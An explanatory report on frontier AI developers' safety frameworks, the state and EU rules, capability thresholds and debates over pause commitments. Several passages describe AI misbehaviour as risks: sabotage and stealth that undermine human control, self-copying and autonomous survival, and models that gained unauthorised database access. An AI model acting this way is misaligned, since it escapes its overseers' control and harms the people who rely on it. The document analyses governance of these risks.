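# Safety frameworks and risk assessment before the release of new and updated frontier AI models

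## What safety frameworks and model updates are

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains which severe dangers it tests its models for, which test results require stronger safeguards, and who decides on release. These frameworks cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The practice began voluntarily in 2023, and about a dozen companies now follow it. California has made it compulsory for the largest developers, and New York and Illinois will do so in January 2027 and January 2028 respectively. The European Union expects an equivalent document from developers who sign its Code of Practice.

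### Frontier models and why developers assess them

A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary today, so legislators wanted a threshold they could count. They chose the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The European threshold is 10^25, a tenth of that. Training computation is a rough measure of ability, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less of it, and two models trained with the same amount may differ a good deal in what they can do for a would-be attacker. The threshold therefore determines who has to assess a model but doesn't measure how dangerous the model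 is.

A model's abilities emerge in training rather than being written in one by one, and developers discover them largely through testing. If testing comes after release, the public gets the model before anyone knows what it can do, and if the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can take them back. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, points to models that have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

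The rules cover only severe harm. Other branches of law deal with lesser problems, such as a chatbot giving one customer bad tax advice. New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The EU's Code covers a wider range of risks. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code must always assess weapons risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and must also look for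 other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

### Framework, assessment and report

The framework is the set of rules that covers all of a developer's frontier models. The assessment is the work that people do on a particular model under those rules, and the report is their account of that work. Newcomers easily confuse the three, partly because companies publish them under similar names.

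A safety framework might require a company to add filters and tighter security before releasing a model that can give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. When a new model is nearly ready, staff and outside experts assess it by asking it laboratory questions, comparing its answers with what a novice could find unaided, and judging whether it has reached that threshold. A full assessment is the complete cycle of identifying the risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adding safeguards and assessing again. Afterwards, the company writes up what it tested, what it found and why it released the model.

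The write-up goes by several names, depending on its reader:

- A **system card** is a developer's public document on one model's tests and safeguards, usually issued at release.
- A **Model Report** is what the EU's Code requires a developer to give the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, before release.
- A **transparency report** is the public report that the American state laws require at or before release. A developer may fold it into a system card.
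- A **Risk Report** is Anthropic's periodic public assessment of the risks of all its models together.

Safety frameworks have no common name. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's Code uses the term "Safety and Security Framework", and the state laws use "frontier AI framework". Anthropic has also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept to its framework therefore has to establish first which of the two is at issue.

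The distinction also matters in enforcement, because New York's attorney general will be able to seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to comply with its own framework. A company could have an excellent framework but skip a test it calls for, or run every test carefully but publish a misleading account of them. A reviewer who reads only the system card may miss either failure.

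Developers choose for themselves how much risk they will accept, even under the EU's Code. CSET argues that setting the criteria in advance is a safeguard because a company then cannot quietly relax them when a launch date is near. The company can still rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but the state laws require large developers to publish material changes within 30 days, and New York and Illinois also require them to publish a justification.

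### What counts as a model update

A model's development usually continues after release. Here, a model update means any change to a released model or its setting that could alter its risk. There are five main kinds.

- **Further training.** The developer trains a released chatbot on several thousand more worked answers from doctors, so that it handles medical questions better.
- **Tools.** An assistant that could only write text gets a web browser and a payment function, and can now book a train ticket.
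- **Run-time computing.** The developer adds a "think longer" button, and the model spends ten minutes on a tax question where it used to spend ten seconds.
- **Safeguards.** After complaints from teachers, the developer loosens a filter that had been blocking chemistry homework.
- **Access.** A feature that a few hundred paying testers had been using opens to everyone.

Only further training changes the weights. The other four changes can still alter a model's risk, even though the model file is the same one the developer tested. Someone who fails to get dangerous instructions from a model that has ten seconds to respond may succeed when it has ten minutes, and a loosened filter may let through answers that the earlier tests never reached. The EU's Code accounts for this by requiring developers to examine sources of risk beyond a model's abilities, including its tendencies and the circumstances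 of its use, such as how closely people oversee it. The state laws refer to a "substantially modified version" of a model and leave each large developer to explain in its framework what counts as one.

Later training can also bring a model under the law for the first time. New York and Illinois count the computation used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and a further 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning some months later, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, though neither run reached the threshold alone.

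### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It defined levels of model ability and the protections the company would need at each level. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, which graded models from low to critical risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

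That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The commitments had no enforcement mechanism, but they meant that outsiders could ask any leading developer about what had been the practice of three laboratories. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic's example.

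The quality of the frameworks lagged behind their number. In mid-2025 CSET summarised recent reviews of company practice, which found that hardly any developer had defined what level of risk it would accept. Fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. In the findings that open the amended RAISE Act, New York's legislators credited the major developers with establishing frameworks as a best practice, but said that not all developers were giving the public consistent and sufficient information. The laws that followed largely turn the frameworks that companies invented into a legal requirement.

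### Who is bound, and from when

| Law | Computing used in training | Who owes a framework | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | More than 10^25 operations | Developers who follow the Code | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2026 |
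| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

Under the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer may contest this, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of models in this category must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*,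 2025).

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties, and the requirement to write a framework comes from its Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta refused to sign on the ground that the Code restricts innovation. Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, and the Code remains a fair guide to the depth of work that regulators will expect.

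California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws, and it has two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Only "large" developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also have a safety framework (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York and Illinois use the same two tiers, and in both states only large developers have to summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model without having to tell the public about its risks. Few companies of that size can afford such training, so the gap probably affects few developers for now.

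Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment that she had negotiated with legislators, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the original article, so the 2025 text is out of date. It also moved the law's start date to January 1, 2027. Public.Law's copy of the code, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, still showed that date when checked on November 10, 2026. The law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, and exempts academic research by the state's accredited universities.

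Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that it is the first state AI law to require an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor every year begin on January 1, 2028. The clause on transparency reports sets no later date, so on a plain reading developers must produce those reports from the start of 2027, a year before the state requires the framework on which a large developer's report is supposed to be based. This gap should matter little in practice, since the same companies already need a framework in California.

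*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three laws a de facto national standard. That is fair for the definitions, which are almost word for word the same in New York and Illinois. The duties differ more. New York requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while Illinois requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it, so a company that wants one document for every state would do well to write it for New York.

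Congress could still displace all three. In June 2026, days after President Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The draft's rules for frontier models closely track the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the bill passed in that form, the work a developer had done to prepare for the state rules would probably still be useful.

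### The order of the work

The European process is the most explicit, and the topics that the state laws prescribe for a framework fit into the same sequence.

1. Set the thresholds in the framework, and describe the safeguards that each one calls for.
2. When a new model or an update is on its way, decide whether it needs a full assessment or whether earlier findings still hold.
3. Identify the risks, and write out how each could lead to real harm.
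4. Test the model, gather other evidence, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the result with the thresholds.
5. If the risk is too high, add safeguards, test them, and assess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once they are in place.
6. Decide whether to release the model. Wide use inside the company needs its own decision, often an earlier one.
7. Make named people responsible for each step, and check that they followed the framework.
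8. Report to regulators and the public, and watch for incidents and new findings that send the work back to step 2.

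## Setting the capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would call for stronger safeguards. Developers set one by working backwards from a severe harm. They choose an area of risk, trace a path from the model to that harm, find the step where people now get stuck, and define the threshold as the ability that would get them past it.

### From a path to harm to a written threshold

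The choice of risk areas matters because testers have no threshold to test against in an area the developer left out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions that a risk must meet before the company sets thresholds for it. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to build tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe. It must also be new, meaning that the same people could not have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must either happen at once or become inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

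In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. It cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, and noted that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Secrecy makes the harm harder for OpenAI to measure but, unlike the physical barriers, doesn't make it less likely. When a risk is missing from a framework, a reviewer should find out whether the developer thinks it is small or can't test for it.

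After choosing a risk area, the developer identifies what currently prevents severe harm there. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), analysts identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then set the threshold at the minimal set of abilities a model would need to do so. If they included an ability that the path doesn't require, a model could be dangerous without reaching the threshold.

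The thresholds for biological weapons are the most fully worked out. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Someone with only basic training is likely to get stuck on practical problems, such as what to do when a laboratory process goes wrong. A model therefore reaches OpenAI's lower threshold if it gives such a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

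Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a hypothetical programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, trying to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The programme has none of the few hundred world-leading specialists who could take the design through to use. A model that could substitute for such a specialist would cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The area of risk is the same as in OpenAI's example, but the obstacle is different, so testers have to look for a different ability.

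Each threshold also needs a baseline, since "help" means help beyond what people already had. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the best AI models of 2023, and Google with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline accounts for help that accumulates across releases. If developers compared each model only with the one before it, the total help available to an attacker could keep growing without any single release adding enough to cross a threshold.

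The developers also differ on how much harm they consider severe or catastrophic. OpenAI considers harm severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far above the legal threshold for catastrophic risk in New York and Illinois (more than 50 people, or $1 billion), so a model could pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense and stay below every threshold OpenAI has set. Google gives no figure. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, not a statutory one, and gives existential threats as an example.

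### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI grades its thresholds as High or Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, and a Critical model introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels cover severe harm. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic has four thresholds and does not grade them.

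| Risk area | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google (version 3.1, April 2026) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | **High:** gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | **Critical:** helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm at severe scale. **Tracked:** helps the same actors, with a material risk of significant harm. Both also cover nuclear and radiological weapons | **Non-novel weapons:** significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential. **Novel weapons:** substitutes for scarce world-leading specialists |
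| Cyberattack | **High:** automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. **Critical:** develops working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal | **Critical:** gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
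| Automated AI research | **High:** equals a strong mid-career research engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher. **Critical:** fully automates AI research | **Critical (acceleration):** its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. **Critical (automation):** can do the work of any Google team that improves AI abilities, at comparable cost | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation |
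| Misalignment | None; related abilities are research categories | **Tracked:** has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | People rely on it heavily and give it wide access, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Manipulation | None | **Critical (exploratory):** can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | None |

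The three developers agree most closely on biological weapons and automated research, but they differ on cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for them, although OpenAI's most capable released models have reached the top of OpenAI's own cyber scale. Anthropic limits this policy to the catastrophic risks it ranks highest and deals with other risks elsewhere, so a reviewer cannot learn from it what cyber result would make Anthropic add safeguards.

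The method works poorly for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, because there is no human attacker whose obstacle one could look for. Anthropic solves this with a threshold that depends partly on use. A model crosses it if it has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets. An existing model could therefore cross the threshold because its developer gave it more access, even if its abilities had not changed. Google considers only ability, and treats a model as having reached the level when Google cannot rule out the danger, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the model is safe.

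A developer also has to decide what happens when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before release if a model reaches High, and during development as well if it reaches Critical. For self-improvement, it requires only tighter security at High. Google recommends a level of protection against theft of the weights for each Critical level, using a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. The recommendation is a strengthened version of level 2 for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, level 3 for accelerated research, and level 4 for fully automated research. Where a developer sets its thresholds does not show how firmly it has promised to act on them.

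Other large developers used similar methods in their 2025 frameworks. Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and set its highest threshold where a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios in its framework. Microsoft graded model capabilities in weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy from low to critical. Amazon set one critical threshold each for weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research. xAI relied more on numerical limits for test results, which also have problems.

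### What the EU Code demands of a tier

The EU's Code calls its thresholds systemic risk tiers. Measure 4.1 asks developers to define them in terms of what a model can do, to make them measurable, and to include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. (It also asks for a safety margin, the distance that a developer keeps between a test result and the tier.)

The demand for an unreached tier starts to matter in practice when a model reaches the top of the scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated three new models High for cyberattack and for biological and chemical weapons, and none High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published four months later, covered two models, Astra and Sol. According to the card, which the writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models are at Critical for cyberattack and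 High for biological and chemical weapons, and Astra is the first model at High for self-improvement that OpenAI has released to the public.

Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so its scale for cyberattack can no longer distinguish these models from a much more dangerous successor. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May and which also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Any further cyberattack tier for the Code's purposes would have to be in that document. Google could have the same problem, since it has only one level for cyberattack.

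Anthropic has more difficulty with the requirement that tiers be measurable. It writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to argue from all the evidence, but concedes that they may differ a lot on what makes a good argument. This position is scientifically defensible but hard to reconcile with that requirement.

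### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic has gone furthest in trying to make a difficult threshold precise. The worry is that AI systems could take over improving AI, and that new abilities, along with every other risk in the table, would then arrive faster than people can respond. The threshold nominally covers research in any field where fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, which it thinks is easier to measure and probably closer to what current models do well.

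A model can cross the threshold in either of two ways. One is substitution: the models could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities overall to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- The baseline is what progress would be without significant help from AI. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect on that basis and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models.
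- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers use 3 times as much computing each year and improve their methods enough to get 3 times as much out of each unit of it, for a 9-fold "effective scale-up" per year. Since growth multiplies, two years' progress in one would be a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scale-up. An 18-fold scale-up in a year, twice the 9-fold baseline, would be only about 1.3 times as fast, because log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3.

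The example also shows how much automation would have to achieve. Suppose that computing still grew 3-fold a year, because chips and power stations take time to build. Methods would then have to improve 27-fold in a year to reach the 81-fold total, which is three years of improvement at the usual 3-fold a year. Doubling what each researcher gets done would not be enough. As Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

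The crossing could be hard to detect in time. After three months, the effective scale-up would be about 1.7-fold at the baseline rate and 3-fold at the doubled rate, a gap that could come from one unusually good training run. After a year, the gap between 9-fold and 81-fold would be obvious, but the company would already have had a year of the progress that the threshold is meant to catch. Anthropic can count acceleration that it *expects*, so it need not wait for the data. It would then be acting on a forecast, which is easier to dispute when a lot of money depends on the answer.

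The baseline is also hard to estimate. It is the pace of progress when AI contributes little to AI research, and real conditions move further from that every year. Anthropic can no longer observe this pace, so it has to compare its actual progress with an estimate of how fast progress would be without AI tools.

Outsiders are even less able to judge whether the threshold has been crossed, because the evidence is in the company's own research records. Google argues that this makes the company the right judge. In other areas, a determined attacker might get more out of a model than the testers did, but Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it considers its own rate of progress good evidence. This is a good reason to use internal data, though the public must then rely on the company to interpret the data honestly. That interpretation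 matters more at Anthropic, where crossing the threshold triggers, among other things, compulsory outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. Anthropic therefore decides whether the threshold for that review has been met.

The other two developers' thresholds have similar weaknesses. Google's acceleration level applies once a model "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, so Google can only confirm it afterwards. OpenAI has two indicators for its Critical threshold. The early one is a superhuman research agent, and the late one is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. With only the late indicator, OpenAI would notice far too late, because by Anthropic's arithmetic, five times the speed would turn a 9-fold increase in a year into a 59,049-fold one (9 to the fifth power).

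An earlier threshold is the best remedy available. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement serves this purpose, because the company wants to have made significant progress on security and safety research by the time a model reaches it, well before Critical. Anthropic introduced a similar threshold in March 2025, when it split its research threshold in two and set the lower level at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The 2026 policy has only the higher threshold, though Anthropic remarks there that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured ones. Adding them would be sensible, and the lower threshold from 2025 is an obvious place to start.

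### How thresholds fail

Vague wording is the most common fault. Google's level for weapons depends on whether a model gives help "in reference scenarios" that leads to harm "at severe scale", but the framework neither describes the scenarios nor quantifies the scale, so two honest assessors could disagree about the same results. OpenAI's cyber thresholds are more concrete, but they still depend on what counts as a "reasonably hardened" target and how many systems count as "many". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor but singled out the cyber thresholds as a concern.

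On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it tightened its controls then. It did not conclude that the model had reached Critical until September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). A developer that waited for certainty would have tightened its controls more than three weeks later.

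A test score makes a threshold less vague, but the test can become less useful as models improve. Once nearly all models score close to full marks, the test no longer separates a worrying model from a harmless one, a problem researchers call saturation. A score may also measure the wrong thing. In its August 2025 framework, xAI accepted a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biological and chemical weapons. This is a useful check on refusals, but it doesn't measure what the model could do for someone who got past them.

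Anthropic tried setting its tests in advance but stopped in October 2024. It reasoned that predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger warnings far too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Since then it has moved towards arguing from the evidence as a whole.

OpenAI describes each capability threshold in words, but also gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests a model may have crossed the capability threshold. An internal group of senior staff then weighs the scores with the other evidence and can order deeper study, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts. When a test saturates, OpenAI can replace it without changing the capability threshold. The GPT-6.2 system card has separate sets of biological tests for the High and Critical thresholds. Mowshowitz reports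 that Astra and Sol did slightly worse than earlier models on the High tests and made a little progress on the Critical ones. The High tests alone would not have shown this progress, which is the change that now matters.

The most serious failure is when a developer redefines a threshold as its models approach it. Outsiders can find this hard to tell apart from a revision based on what the developer has learned, as OpenAI's handling of persuasion shows. OpenAI's original framework had thresholds for a model's power to persuade, the highest of which involved convincing almost anyone to act on a belief. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, arguing that it did not meet the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI still has to respond to the problem itself,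 even if society must respond too.

Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. A model that could talk almost anyone into anything would be capable of severe harm. Persuasion fits OpenAI's other conditions poorly because the damage builds up slowly and is hard to measure, but that is a reason to study it, and OpenAI did not even make it a research category. Google has kept a threshold for manipulation and labels it exploratory, which is a more honest way to handle a risk that nobody yet knows how to test for. The EU's Code requires companies to cover manipulation, so OpenAI has had to take it up again in its governance framework.

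### When a revision is justified

Developers wrote the first thresholds before any model came near them, so some were bound to be wrong. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as grounds for stronger safeguards. A year later, it concluded that this ability, at the level it had described, did not justify them. Reaching that level would instead prompt more testing and faster preparation. Keeping the old threshold would have meant spending effort on safeguards the company no longer thought necessary, possibly taking effort away from those it did.

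Anthropic's policy changes in 2026 show why capability thresholds need revision. It rewrote the entire policy in February. In April it changed how it would judge automated research, to better match its original intent. In May it revised the threshold for novel weapons to track the danger more closely. In July it revisited automated research and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

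A puzzling case prompted the July change. AI tools could make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, yet leave the overall pace the same because progress would have slowed without them. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and when the pace is steady there may be a strong argument that it will stay steady.

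The distinction is real, and the earlier wording had left it open. But the answer makes the threshold harder to cross. If whatever was slowing progress went away (a shortage of chips, say), the hidden acceleration would appear all at once. A company that relies on AI for most of its research also has to worry about sabotage and weak oversight, whatever the pace. The policy covers some of this elsewhere, by counting full substitution as a crossing at any speed and by setting a separate threshold for misalignment. It still leaves a gap for a company whose models do most of the research but could not yet do all of it.

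Still, Anthropic recorded each change with its date and at least a short reason, so outsiders can dispute the changes. To judge such a reason, or one of the justifications that New York and Illinois will require, a reviewer should look first at the timing. A threshold that a developer loosens just after a model has done well on the relevant tests deserves more suspicion than one loosened a year earlier. The reviewer can also ask whether the stated reason would have held before those results came in, and apply the old wording to the new model. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the developer should explain publicly why it is no longer worried about the original danger.

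OpenAI's 2025 framework says that the company expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes that update as still to come, though Astra was already suspected of having reached the threshold. The company will now be rewriting its thresholds when it already knows how capable its models are.

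## Deciding how binding the commitments are

A threshold is useful only if the developer does something when a model reaches it, so the developer has to decide how firmly to promise a response. The firmest option is to promise that if a model can do X, the developer will not release it without Y. Outsiders can check afterwards whether Y was in place. A softer option is to set a public goal with a date. The developer grades itself on the goal and can miss it without having to hold back a model. The developer can also commit only to publishing its reasons each time for thinking a model is safe enough, without promising any particular safeguard.

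A fixed promise works best when its author already knows what the safeguard should be. Promises about models several generations away are harder to write, because the promised safeguard may turn out to be useless or impossible. Anthropic had this problem with its policy, and in February 2026 it replaced most of its fixed promises with goals and arguments.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked the right protections, a promise it calls an if-then commitment. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) recalled, when announcing the rewrite, that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It hoped that governments would be helping by the time its models needed those levels.

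The promise had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to act. From then on the promise depended on what rivals did, but the exception was in a footnote and many readers took the promise to be binding.

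Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, credits the old version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* with making the company's models harder to jailbreak (to trick past their safeguards). The work needed many teams with other priorities, and a public promise got them to cooperate. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

Anthropic had more trouble with the security half of ASL-3. Some staff thought it required protecting the model weights from theft even by Anthropic's own skilled engineers, while others thought it required much less. A revision that took effect on May 14, 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came more from large numbers of people getting past the filters than from theft by a few employees. That reasoning is sensible, but the company still narrowed a fixed promise in the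 same month that it fell due. How binding such a promise is therefore depends on the procedure for changing it.

### What replaced it

Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans are fairly modest. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse, report on its models' tendencies and its monitoring of them, and carry out a list of security and oversight projects for the automated-research threshold.

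The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding. At each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic expects this to require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

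Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for the lost promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, many of them with dates. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, highlights world-class internal attack testing by January 1, 2027, and a broad improvement in security by July 1, 2027. These are public goals, not hard commitments, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one merely because it cannot meet it. Anthropic also says in the Roadmap that automated AI research could arrive as soon as early 2027, so the broad security work could finish months after the models it is supposed to protect exist.

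The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It has to state how much risk remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic can still release a model after an unfavorable conclusion, but it has to explain why.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's official reason is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all parties accepted a burden but each loses by accepting it alone. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

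1. The total danger depends on all frontier developers, so one company's restraint cannot keep it low.
2. At the higher thresholds, a single company cannot provide adequate safeguards and still develop models at speed.
3. If Anthropic stopped, its rivals would carry on.
4. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence policy.
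5. The pause would not move governments to act, because the evidence of danger would be too unclear.

If all this is right, a promise to pause could make the world less safe.

Few people would dispute that the danger depends on what all developers do. To show that one company cannot provide the safeguards alone, Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls level 5 security "currently not possible". But Anthropic itself recommends roughly level 4, so the quotation is weaker evidence than it seems. Karnofsky makes the more relevant point that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that the only plausible ways to withstand state-backed attackers by then were to pause, potentially for years, or to restrict the models so much that the effect would be similar. The release delays of 2026, covered in a later section, were much shorter than such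 a pause.

The claim about unclear evidence has the best support. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that paused on this evidence might well look alarmist. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that could have spurred action. Nobody has tried it, so neither prediction has been tested.

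The claim that rivals would carry on is also an opinion, but a widely shared one. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky goes further, saying that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. That fits poorly with the official reason. If some rivals would rather race than have everyone slow down, mutual promises cannot solve the problem, and only regulation would hold those rivals back.

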